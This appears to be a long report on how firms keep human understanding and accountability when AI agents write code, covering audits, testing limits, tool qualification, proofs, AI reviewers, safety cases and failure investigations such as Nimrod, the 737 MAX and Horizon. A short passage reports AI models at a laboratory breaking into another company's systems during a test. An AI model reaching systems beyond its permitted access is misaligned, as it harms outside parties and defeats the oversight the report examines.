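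The most damaging tricks happen before the audit. A team can move awkward code into tier 2, where nobody will test it, or leave it off the list of modules. The person who draws the sample should therefore make the list from the code itself and check any code that recently changed tier. Examiners can also be too lenient. If the ledger and authentication designers examine each other, both have a reason to go easy, so the company should bring in an outside engineer for at least a few sessions.

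### When someone fails

When the accountable person fails an audit, the company should deal with the module before it considers consequences for that person's career. The deputy takes the same kind of test with new questions. If he passes, he temporarily becomes the module's holder. If he fails too, nobody at the company can answer for that code, and the company's agents should stop changing it except for urgent repairs, which the head of the design authority must personally approve.

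The designer then needs time to rebuild her knowledge. She might trace real refunds through the code, ask the product team about the contract, and work with an agent to simplify any code she can't follow. Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues recommend this kind of restructuring because it forces people to engage with the code again. After perhaps two weeks, she takes another test on the same module with different tasks.

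If she fails again, the company should ask why before it replaces her. If agents were changing more tier 1 code than the designers had time to read, a new designer would fail too, and the manager who let the changes through is more responsible than she is. If she had the time and still couldn't learn the module, somebody else should be accountable for it.

One of the reviewed sources says firms should never track or report individual comprehension scores, and the reviewers agree that using scores to judge performance would teach people to hide what they don't know. This is hard to reconcile with naming one person as a module's holder, because a failed audit of the module identifies her as the person who failed. The payments company can reduce the conflict by recording only whether each module has a competent holder, and by keeping the results out of decisions about pay. It should also let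 designers report gaps in their own understanding at any time, and give them the same help they would get after a failed audit without recording a failure. But if someone signs a change knowing that she can't explain it, the company can fairly treat that as misconduct.

The board should see how many modules have no holder, how long each has been without one, and the 14% that a perfect audit leaves open.

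## When evidence can stand in for understanding

Even if every ledger module has a competent holder, the payments company still releases 36,000 lines of customer-facing code a week that nobody has read. It accepts that code on other evidence, mainly tests. Some very experienced programmers go much further and argue that people should almost never read what their agents write.

### The case against reading

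Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming guide *Clean Code*, posted on 23 July 2026 that he reads none of his agents' code, because he would lose the benefit of their speed (quoted in Seemann, *Releasing AI-generated software*, 2026). He constrains the agents with measures such as tests, quality metrics and mutation testing, in which a program makes small changes to the code to see whether the tests fail. According to Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026), he compared not reading the code to not reviewing the binary that a compiler generates.

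Haldar's *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* describes how programmers moved from wiring to punched cards, then to compiled languages and cloud services. Each step let them forget something. An app developer can't keep the compiler, the operating system and the processor in her head as well as the app. Haldar calls abstraction a licence to forget, and argues that it makes Naur's kind of theory possible, because a theory has to fit in a human brain. On this view, people should understand whichever layer their decisions depend on.

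Kindel (2026) explains in *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* that programmers came to rely on reading code because specifications and comments were often wrong, while the code always showed what the program did. He now studies the specification, the automated checks and the running product, and opens the code only when something looks odd. He says he built or upgraded five significant products in 120 days without seeing a line of code. He has programmed since 1981 and has led teams whose products reached tens of millions of people, so he isn't naive about the risks, but four months is a short trial given that Naur's compiler took about ten years to decay.

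Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then remembered that reading never guaranteed it. Reviews are among the better ways to find bugs, but some bugs still get through. In *AI-generated tests as ceremony* (2026), published in January, he had stressed that an effective review takes concentrated effort, not a quick scan of dozens of files. By October he saw no inherent barrier to a release process run entirely by AI. It would only have to work better than the human process, though he doesn't claim that it does yet.

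Martin has since changed his methods. Goldsmith (2026) reports in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* that in August Martin still barely looked at the code, but said that controlling the agents took all his engineering skill. He also advised people to read an agent's audit of its own work very carefully, especially the list of things it had not done. By October, according to Seemann, he had "walked back" his use of the harness, the system of constraints around the agents. A firm that copied his July arrangement would therefore be copying something he had already revised, although this does not mean he had gone back to reading code.

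### Where the compiler comparison breaks down

A reader replied to Kindel that compilers are reproducible and AI output isn't. That difference is real, but the main problem is that the agent's program contains choices nobody has considered. This would still be true if a firm saved the program and ran it unchanged for years.

The more important difference is what the programmer can rely on. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, from Mozilla.ai, points out that even a library nobody on the team has read comes with a legible contract, so its users know what it does and roughly where it will fail. An agent's code has no such contract. The agent has to settle questions that its instructions left open, as with the clinic engineer's request for reminders, and nobody knows which assumptions the model made.

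Kindel would answer that the specification should settle them, and he puts most of his effort into it. But a specification precise enough to cover every case starts to resemble a program. Feng and colleagues draw the same lesson from earlier waves of abstraction, which moved the difficulty of programming elsewhere without removing it. Both sides want people to understand what the software must do, but they disagree about how much of that a team can write down in advance and whether its checks would reveal the rest.

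Aviation engineers check a compiler's output rather than simply trusting it. They seldom put the compiler itself through formal approval, because testing the compiled program also tests the compiler's work. For the most critical software, they must also examine any machine instructions they can't trace back to the source code.

### What a tool must prove

DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers tools. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a developer who wants to rely on a tool's output without fully verifying it by hand must qualify the tool. Qualifying a tool means showing that people can trust it enough to leave its output partly or wholly unchecked.

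The work required depends on the damage the tool could do. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft, whereas a testing tool can fail to detect one. DO-330 has five levels, with level 1 the strictest. Level 5 is often enough for a tool that only checks code. It requires the developer to state what the tool has to do and show that it does so in the setting where it will be used. A generator whose unchecked output goes into the most critical flight software needs level 1, which also requires evidence of how the tool's makers specified, designed and tested it.

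A coding agent fits this scheme poorly:

- **There is no fixed right answer.** The definition of a programming language determines what a compiler should produce, but no document separates the acceptable reminder services from the harmful ones.
- **The tool keeps changing.** Qualification applies to a particular version in a particular setting, and vendors regularly update and retire their models.
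- **The makers can't trace its behaviour.** They can describe how they trained a model, but they can't link its choices to written requirements as the makers of an ordinary code generator can.

A good record isn't a substitute for understanding. Suppose the payments company checked 299 of an agent's changes, drawn at random, and found no faults. It could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes were faulty. But at a fault rate just under 1%, a team that merges thirteen changes a day would still merge a faulty one about every eight working days.

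The more promising approach is to leave the agent unqualified and verify everything it produces. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, said that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such checks, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The statement covers AI tools in general and doesn't mention coding agents. Its condition is also hard to meet, because a sample of tests is not full verification.

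More detailed rules are still being developed. In June, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on its latest AI concept paper, which covers AI in aviation operations, including systems that run with no person present. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical products, lists a draft ISO standard with an appendix on qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard, ED-324, due at the end of 2026. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) concludes that AI-written code accepted with minimal review currently has no path to certification for safety-critical systems.

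### Tests

A test shows that a program gave the expected answer in one case. Thousands of tests can give good reason for confidence, but only about the kinds of cases somebody thought to include. Seemann considers a missing test the most common mistake, even in careful test-first programming, because the programmer may never realise it is missing.

Tests also tend to preserve whatever the code already does. *Link: Test Coverage Won't Save You* (2026) quotes Jenn Cooper, technology chief at Forestwalk, making this point. Her tests can confirm that a change left the old behaviour intact, but not that the old behaviour was right. If the ledger has always rounded refunds the wrong way, a test based on last month's output will fail when someone corrects the rounding.

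Even a perfect set of tests can't show that a failure is extremely rare. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%, which is *t* = ln 20 / λ, or about 3/λ.

| Claim about the failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one copy running day and night |
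|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| Below 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| Below 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The last row is roughly what aviation regulators expect for failures that would destroy an airliner. Nobody can demonstrate it by testing, which is one reason standards such as DO-178C require so much evidence about how developers built and checked the software. A single failure during the test also raises the required test time, which for the second row goes from 30,000 hours to about 47,000.

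A software firm can save time by running many copies at once; 179 copies would accumulate 30,000 hours in a week. But those hours must be representative of real use. The clinics' reminder service failed after four months because the appointments table had grown, and running even a thousand copies for a week on a small table would not have revealed the problem.

Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever the code changes. If agents change the ledger every week, one copy never runs the same code for more than 168 hours. A week without failures supports only the claim that the ledger fails less than once in 56 hours. The company can argue that a small change leaves most of the earlier evidence valid, but somebody has to understand the ledger well enough to say which evidence still applies.

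### Proof

Formal methods use mathematics to show that a program has a certain property for every possible input. Aerospace Testing International gives the example of division by zero, which tests can find but a proof can rule out. If Camargo's imaginary developer had required such a proof, the enrolment program could not have gone live with 1 / 0 in it, whether or not she read the code.

Proof suits AI-written code because the method doesn't depend on who wrote the program or why. It also avoids the difficulty with qualifying agents, because the checker can be an ordinary program that gives the same result every time. Wei and Zhu built a system called FORGE on this principle. A language model drafts the code, established engineering tools check it against formal models, and the process repeats until the code passes. The developer never has to read the models. So far FORGE has produced evidence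 for Java programs that is relevant to the standards, and Wei and Zhu describe this as a step toward certification.

A proof establishes only that the code meets the stated property, assuming that the hardware, the database and other programs behave as expected. Suppose the clinic firm had proved that its service texts every patient whose appointment was entered in the previous week. Even if the proof were correct, a patient whose visit a clinic entered under an old date could still get no text. If developers don't read the formal models, somebody still has to read the list of properties and look for what is missing, which takes knowledge of the clinics more than knowledge of mathematics.

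### A second model as reviewer

An AI reviewer can read all 36,000 lines without getting bored. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes before they are merged. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents before they reached users.

Catching a third of the bugs is impressive, since all of them had already got past the engineers and checks of the time, but about two-thirds would still have gone through. The reviewer's practical value also depends on how many harmless changes it would have held up. Anthropic presents the result as Claude catching mistakes that Anthropic's engineers had missed, and the rate might be different when Claude reviews code that Claude wrote.

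One cause can defeat several safeguards at once, which engineers call common-cause error. Suppose agents introduce 1,000 faults in a year, the tests miss 100 of them, and an AI reviewer also misses one fault in ten. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the tests' misses, about 10 faults get through. If the reviewer misses half of the faults that the tests missed, 50 get through. Each safeguard catches 90% of faults in both cases, so the company can't tell from those rates how safe the combination is.

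In *Recent Changes*, Fowler (2026) calls automated testing problematic when agents write both the program and its tests. Mozilla.ai's article explains that such tests may only confirm the model's own assumptions, but it includes no measurements.

People have this weakness too. In a 1986 paper, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Six never failed, and the others were all right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, far more than if their failures had been independent. The programmers had tended to make mistakes at the same difficult points. An engineer who had three versions vote on each answer would therefore have got less protection than she expected.

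AI models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. The 60% figure comes from test questions, so it doesn't carry over to code review. Still, the result suggests that using a reviewer model from another vendor helps less than it appears to, and that the problem may not shrink as models improve.

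A firm can reduce the overlap by giving each reviewer different information as well as a different model. Willison (2026) describes a security audit of his software in which he and a colleague used agents running different models. For most problems, one of them produced a test that exposed the fault and the other produced the repair, so two people also looked at each of these problems. The payments company could give the agent that writes the tests the contract with the shops but not the new code. That agent would then be less likely to copy the code's mistakes, though a mistake in the contract would still mislead both agents.

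According to Goldsmith, Martin noticed that an agent auditing finished work often finds things to fix, and that the same model almost always passes the work on a second audit. A firm should give little weight to the second result, because the agent is then judging repairs based on its own findings.

Goldsmith, whose company sells automation for AI agents, distinguishes advisers from interlocks. On a factory machine, an interlock stops the motor while the guard is open, whatever the operator says. A mutation test or a fixed security rule can block a change in the same way, but a confident description can sway an AI reviewer or a tired colleague. *Generation and Verification* (2026), on software for cars, adds that a check is unreliable if the agent can skip it, and gives developers a tool to run the verification themselves.

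Fixed checks can also mislead. The same researchers found that AI-written C code scored better than code from the engineers' finished products. They attributed the difference to how the checkers score code, and did not conclude that the AI's code was better. If a firm relies on such scores, its agents will produce code that scores well, whether or not it is better.

### Watching the system in use

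Monitoring provides evidence that the other methods can't, because real customers do things nobody specified. Mozilla.ai's article recommends releasing changes to a few users first, limiting the damage any one part can do, and making it easy to return to the previous version. Engineers who keep large websites running do all three as standard practice, on the assumption that some faults will always get through.

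At the clinic firm, a simple chart of the database's workload would have shown the reminder service accounting for more of it each week. An engineer could have acted months before the diaries failed, without reading the query. But if she had then narrowed the search and some patients had stopped getting texts, the chart would have shown only an improvement. To detect the missing texts, the firm would have had to count patients who arrived without getting one, and nobody would do that without first suspecting that texts could go missing.

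A short trial can also miss a rare fault. Suppose the payments company gives a new refund form to 1% of its shops, which together make 2,000 refunds a day, and the form mishandles one refund in 10,000. There is about an 82% chance that the first day passes without a bad refund. The company would need 30,000 refunds, or fifteen days, for a 95% chance of seeing one, and somebody would still have to recognise it as wrong.

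Monitoring is also morally troubling, because the firm learns from failures that hurt its customers. Mozilla.ai's article suggests recording real use and replaying it in an isolated copy of the system. This is fairly easy for refunds. But if a system could injure people, waiting for the evidence is unacceptable, however good the alarms are.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

The payments company might have passing tests, a proof, an AI review and a first two weeks without reported problems for its refund form. Even a long list like this doesn't show whether the evidence covers the ways the form could do harm. A safety case, the kind of argument that nuclear operators make for their plants, shows this by tying each piece of evidence to part of a claim about safety.

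Agents wrote the form, and nobody has read it. The company wants to claim that no fault in the form can make the ledger pay back more than a customer spent, and that staff will notice other serious faults within a day. It breaks the claim into parts:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The form can't change a balance itself | It has no permission to write to the ledger, and an engineer has tried to make it do so | Somebody gives the form new credentials |
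| The ledger rejects any refund larger than the payment | A proof that covers every amount | A way to overpay that the rule doesn't mention |
| The ledger pays a repeated request only once | Tests, and a replay of last year's requests | A repeat that arrives under a new reference number |
| Staff notice when the form stops working | An alarm when refunds fall to half the usual number, and a monthly drill | A fault that affects only a few small shops |

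If the first three parts hold, a fault in the form can't cause an overpayment. The fourth covers faults that stop refunds, which the company can repair by restoring the old form. With this evidence, nobody needs to read the form's code as long as somebody understands the two ledger rules that the argument depends on. Those rules are among the parts that the authorised designer must understand fully.

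An examiner looks at the second row and asks what happens if a customer who paid £100 gets two refunds of £60 under separate references. Each is smaller than the payment, so the ledger accepts both. The proof is correct, the tests pass, and an AI reviewer given the same written rule would probably have approved the code. All three depend on that rule, which doesn't limit the total refunded. The company has to change the rule so that total refunds can't exceed the payment, and then prove the new rule. The examiner found the gap without reading any code, by asking how the claim could be false while all the evidence was true.

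She might find more in the fourth row. The alarm wouldn't go off if a form failed for only three small shops, so the claim about noticing serious faults within a day is too strong. The company can add an alarm for each shop or weaken the claim. Either is better than leaving the claim unchanged just because the rest of the document looks thorough.

A case of this kind supports running the form as it is now. It doesn't help anyone redesign the form, and any change can invalidate it. Agents can rerun the tests and the proof after each change, but a new credential or a new kind of refund can break the argument even when every automatic check still passes.

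In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training the most capable new models. Such a case would be harder to write than the one for the refund form, because the system it describes doesn't exist when training starts. Evidence from an earlier model would count only to the extent that the new model behaved like it. The case would therefore have to rely on limits outside the model, such as restrictions on what it can reach during training, and on a stated list of observations that would make people stop the run. As with the ledger's rules, somebody would have to understand those limits well.

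### Who must understand the case

An agent could draft the refund form's safety case in minutes, and it would probably read well. That is a reason for caution, because the person who wants to release the form would then have an argument for its safety written by the same kind of system that built it. Organisations have also produced long safety cases that nobody seriously questioned, most notoriously for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft.

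If the company divided responsibility as ONR expects at a nuclear site, the head of the product would own the case and the design authority would challenge it. The owner needs to know what the company is claiming, which assumptions the claim rests on, and which events would oblige her to withdraw the form, but she doesn't need to follow the proof line by line. If a colleague mentions that the form now has access to the ledger, she should realise at once that the first row no longer holds.

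The examiner has to know enough about refunds to think of the two payments of £60, and enough about each method to see what it doesn't establish. He also needs a reason to look for faults, so he shouldn't work for the team that wants the release. Feng and colleagues note that many important requirements concern things outside the software itself, such as legal duties and possible harm to users. The company may therefore need both an engineer and someone who deals with the shops to read the case.

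The company can test the owner's understanding much as it tests its ledger designers. The examiner removes one piece of evidence, such as the replay of last year's requests, and asks which parts of the claim she would still defend and whether she would keep the form running that night. The case for the form might fill three pages, so she has time to learn it, as she never had with the code. If she can only read the pages back to the examiner, the company should give the case to somebody who can defend it or take the form down.

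## What investigations found when knowledge was divided

Three organisations had accepted the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft before one of the aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006. All 14 people aboard died. After a failure like this, an investigator can ask who knew what, who signed, which warnings people missed, and who was held accountable for the result. In several of the best-documented cases, someone other than the person who approved the system knew a fact that could have prevented the harm.

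### Nimrod XV230

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the fire began when fuel touched a very hot surface in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and that the crew couldn't reach. Three changes over twenty years had created the danger. Engineers fitted a hot-air duct to the original Nimrod around 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it about ten years later, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in 1989. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best chance to notice how these changes combined.

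BAE Systems, the manufacturer, analysed the Nimrod's hazards. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work, and the research company QinetiQ was the team's independent adviser. According to the findings reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and never properly assessed the fire hazard around the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the job.

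Haddon-Cave found that the project team had given the task to a fairly junior person with too little supervision, and that both the team and QinetiQ had accepted BAE's work without reading its reports properly. Each of the three organisations could blame the other two. They also assumed that the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had been flying for more than thirty years. When a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in 2004, somebody should have reopened the analysis, but nobody did.

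The review named and criticised ten people from the three organisations. It also examined the role of those above them, who decided how much time and help the signers got. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's finding that financial pressures and cuts had weakened the project team's ability to do its job. News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict* reports that Haddon-Cave held BAE's leadership responsible for the company's culture.

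In 2010 the ministry set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which made named senior officers personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. These officers, called duty holders, include the head of the service and the commanders of fleets and stations. They take advice from engineers, decide whether the risk is tolerable, and can ground the aircraft.

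Having a duty holder gives an investigator someone to question, but an officer who accepts a thick document because two companies have approved it is in no better position than the Nimrod project team was. Haddon-Cave's proposals for safety cases address this problem more directly. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists six principles for the "Risk Cases" he wanted instead, including that they should be succinct, easy to understand and home-grown. A safety case is home-grown only if the people who rely on it worked out the argument themselves, rather than just reading an agent's draft.

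### Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushes the nose down when the wings seem to meet the air at too steep an angle.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by experts from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function. Boeing had spread the information across many documents, which went to separate groups. The FAA knew too little about the software to judge whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. An official could therefore have read every document they received and still not known what MCAS could do.

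Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. At first the system could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, by about 0.6 degrees at high speed, and later by 2.5 degrees at low speed. The panel found that Boeing hadn't consistently updated its hazard assessments as the design changed. Boeing had graded an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", the middle of aviation's five categories, partly because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. The payments company made a similar mistake when it kept its support tool in tier 3 while raising the limit on credits.

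Some people at Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption. The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes a simulator session in 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. It could, and Boeing delivered the aircraft without fixing the problem. Airline pilots couldn't learn about MCAS from their manual, because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave it out.

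Many of the people who approved parts of the design on the FAA's behalf worked for Boeing, and the panel saw signs that the company had put undue pressure on some of them. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its life if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash happened less than five months after the first.

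Boeing's board removed the chief executive, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged only one employee, Mark Forkner, a technical pilot who had dealt with the FAA over manuals and training. A jury acquitted him in 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never told him the software had been made more powerful, which would mean he was vouching for a description that his colleagues knew was out of date.

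### Post Office Horizon

The British Post Office relied on Horizon, accounting software it couldn't properly examine, when deciding whether people had stolen money. From 1999, Horizon recorded how much each branch should have in its till. Fujitsu supplied and ran the system, and its engineers kept a log of known errors and could alter a branch's accounts remotely. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches knew what had happened at their own counters. The Post Office needed to compare what the engineers and the sub-postmasters knew, but it generally accepted Horizon's figures.

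To stay open, sub-postmasters had to sign a declaration at the end of each trading period that their accounts were correct, even when they couldn't explain a shortfall. The Post Office then held them to the figures they had declared, though they had little power to check the accounts or refuse to sign.

Sub-postmasters complained for years, but the Post Office treated their reports as evidence of dishonesty or incompetence at each branch, and so didn't recognise a pattern. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* quotes Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the public inquiry, who concluded that senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon was capable of errors.

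That conclusion comes from the first volume of the inquiry's final report, published in July 2025. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) says the volume covers the human impact and the compensation. According to the inquiry's *End of year newsletter* (2025), the rest of the report will establish who knew what and when. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the police are waiting for the rest before recommending charges.

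So the users were held accountable first, and some went to prison. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* reports that more than £1.2 billion in compensation had by then been paid to 9,100 people. Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chair, said in a statement (Post Office, 2025) that "lots of people made choices over two decades". That is true, and it is also the familiar problem of many hands, which the inquiry can solve only by linking particular choices to particular people.

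A firm whose billing system was written by AI agents could easily repeat the Post Office's mistake on a smaller scale. If a shop disputes a charge that nobody at the firm can explain, the system's figure is poor evidence that the shop is wrong.

### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world for almost 24 hours. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that Microsoft called it "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI" and that British hospitals had to cancel some operations.

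Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, traced the Microsoft 365 outage to a fix to the company's gateway servers, which direct traffic to its services. In some conditions the fix could make a server stop responding. Microsoft released it gradually from July and saw no problems for more than three months. Lamanna said the load tests missed the fault because it was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and the tests had tended to use weaker machines (ITPro, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026).

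Then several ordinary things happened at once. Microsoft's systems moved Teams traffic to gateways that also handled email, while nearly 14% of the capacity was already out of service for another reason and just as North America reached its busiest hours. As some servers locked up, their traffic moved to healthy ones and overloaded those too. A mechanism meant to contain such failures also failed, as Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports.

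Different engineers could presumably have supplied each of these facts, but nobody had reason to put them together before the outage. Even during it, Microsoft took about three hours to establish that its main problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic, according to the timeline in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Woodruff (2026) points out in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that the usual tools for reversing a bad release were useless because the faulty change was months old.

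A missed warning is harder to find here than in the earlier cases. Microsoft had tested the change and released it in stages, and three months without trouble would have reassured almost anyone, as four months had reassured the clinic firm. The best question in July would have been how the test machines differed from the newest machines in use.

Lamanna apologised on behalf of the company and blamed no individual. That seems fair on the published facts, though someone presumably chose the test machines and could explain the choice. Microsoft has promised changes to the system, including smaller failure zones and separate capacity within the gateways.

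### The US ground stop

The next day, the FAA stopped all departures in the United States for more than four hours. L3Harris, the contractor that owns and runs the agency's telecommunications network, had replaced a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that older equipment then received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Radio and radar became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres.

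Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) describes the preliminary explanation that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. An L3Harris technician had tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. When he came back on 13 November, he didn't know that a fault in the fibre line was stopping the router from configuring itself. He forced the change through, and signals flooded the network over a backup line.

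L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent upgrade from copper to fibre. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* sets out both this account and Bedford's, which overlaps with it but points to one technician's installation rather than the equipment. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) notes that L3Harris didn't explain why 68 devices of the same model were already working. Senators had earlier written, in a letter quoted in The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026), that "identifying the device that failed does not establish why it failed".

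The FAA's account of its role changed. Bedford first said that an agency technician had monitored the work. Sources told CNN that the technician was there only to unlock the door, and the FAA later stated that its escort isn't present while the contractor works. The same report, Scripps News' *Sources dispute FAA’s account of oversight before nationwide ground stop*, describes a March 2025 FAA memo under which contractors notified the agency of maintenance instead of requesting permission, and the work would "proceed without FAA approval". The agency denies that this reduced oversight. But if the report is accurate, nobody at the FAA had to understand the change at El Dorado, because the agency didn't have to approve it.

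Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy was more candid the day after Bedford's testimony, telling senators that the department's oversight of contractors was "not to the level we should have" and that people with the necessary skills were hard to find, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). A customer can't be an intelligent customer without those people, no matter what its contract allows it to inspect.

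There had been earlier warnings besides the failed installation. In November 2009 Harris, as the contractor was then called, installed a misconfigured replacement router on the same network, disrupting flights across the country (eWeek, *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure*). The FAA convened a panel to review the network's management and oversight (General Aviation News, 2009). After an outage in Dallas in September 2025, the FAA said that L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked (CBS News, *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*). Roda's *When nobody checks the work* notes that in November 2026 the agency's backup communications ran over the same network as the main ones, and that neither November outage has been linked to AI.

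Duffy's department has asked its Inspector General to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring. The company welcomed the inquiry but disputes Duffy's claim that it didn't hand over test logs. An inquiry limited to the contractor could miss the decision to let work go ahead without approval. Bedford told Congress that the state of the system is "all of our fault", which may be a fair summary of 25 years of neglect but doesn't identify who should be held accountable for the March memo.

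### Incidents at AI laboratories

AI laboratories have to explain a different kind of harm. When a laboratory's models break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, it is possible that no one approved the break-in. An investigator then has to find out who approved the conditions that made it possible: who decided what the models could access, who checked that the limits held, and who was monitoring the models.

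If a laboratory hires a contractor to build or run a test, the contract may settle who pays for a mistake. It also has to name the person who confirms, before the test starts, that the models can't reach anyone else's systems. Otherwise the laboratory and the contractor can each assume that the other has checked. A laboratory has less excuse than the Post Office for relying on a supplier's assurances, because the laboratory built the model itself.

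### Questions for an investigator

The cases suggest questions that an investigator could ask any organisation after an AI-built system fails. Most of the records needed to answer them are easy to keep before a failure but hard to reconstruct afterwards.

| Question | A case where it mattered | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| What fact would have prevented the harm, and who knew it? | Boeing's test pilot needed more than ten seconds | Test results, support tickets, messages between staff, transcripts of agents' sessions |
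| Who could describe the whole function as it stood after the last change? | Boeing scattered its account of MCAS across documents | One current description of the function, and its history of changes |
| What did each signer examine, and how long did she have? | Two organisations accepted the Nimrod case without reading the reports properly | The wording she approved, times of review, the number of changes waiting |
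| Could she have refused, and had anyone refused before? | FAA contractors sent notifications, not requests | Approval rules and their revisions, a list of rejected changes |
| When did the part last gain power, access or users, and who graded it again? | MCAS gained power during development | Dated grades, and the history of permissions and connections |
| How did the tests differ from real use? | Microsoft tested weaker servers | Test settings, and a list of the equipment and data in service |
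| Who had reported trouble, and what happened to the report? | Sub-postmasters complained for years | Complaints, abandoned attempts, earlier incident reports |
| Who was watching when the change took effect, and could they undo it? | The technician had left El Dorado before the trouble became clear | Alarms, duty rotas, results of practice recoveries |
| Who set the pace and the budget? | Cuts weakened the Nimrod project team | Targets, staffing plans, board papers |

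An investigator should secure these records before she starts interviewing, because first accounts often change, as the FAA's account did within a week. If AI built the system, she should also stop anyone from asking an agent to repair the fault until she has a copy of the code, the agent's instructions and its permissions, because a repair can remove the evidence.

On the third question, an approval log might show that the payments company's designer opened a 400-line change at 10:02 and approved it at 10:04. That is good evidence that she didn't study all of it, but it doesn't show whether she was careless or had ninety more changes to approve that morning. The investigator also needs to see her approval queue to tell which.

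### How far the lessons carry over

Most of these faults came from the way organisations divided work, and AI agents don't remove them. A firm can still let a part take on a more critical role than its grade allows for, treat months without trouble as proof of safety, or accept a document because somebody else was supposed to have read it. Agents make some of these faults more likely because they work faster. The three changes that endangered the Nimrod were made over twenty years, but agents could make three such changes in an afternoon, with no incident in between to warn anyone.

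The Horizon inquiry, however, could question witnesses, which an inquiry into an AI-built system may not be able to do in the same way. It heard 298 witnesses and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*. People may forget or lie, but an investigator can compare their accounts and ask them about the differences. The clinic firm has no witness to question about the reasons for its query.

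She may have better records, though. A firm can keep the full transcript of an agent's session, including the instructions, the files it opened and the tests it ran, while nobody has a transcript of the meetings that shaped MCAS. The transcript shows what the agent did more reliably than it shows why the agent did it.

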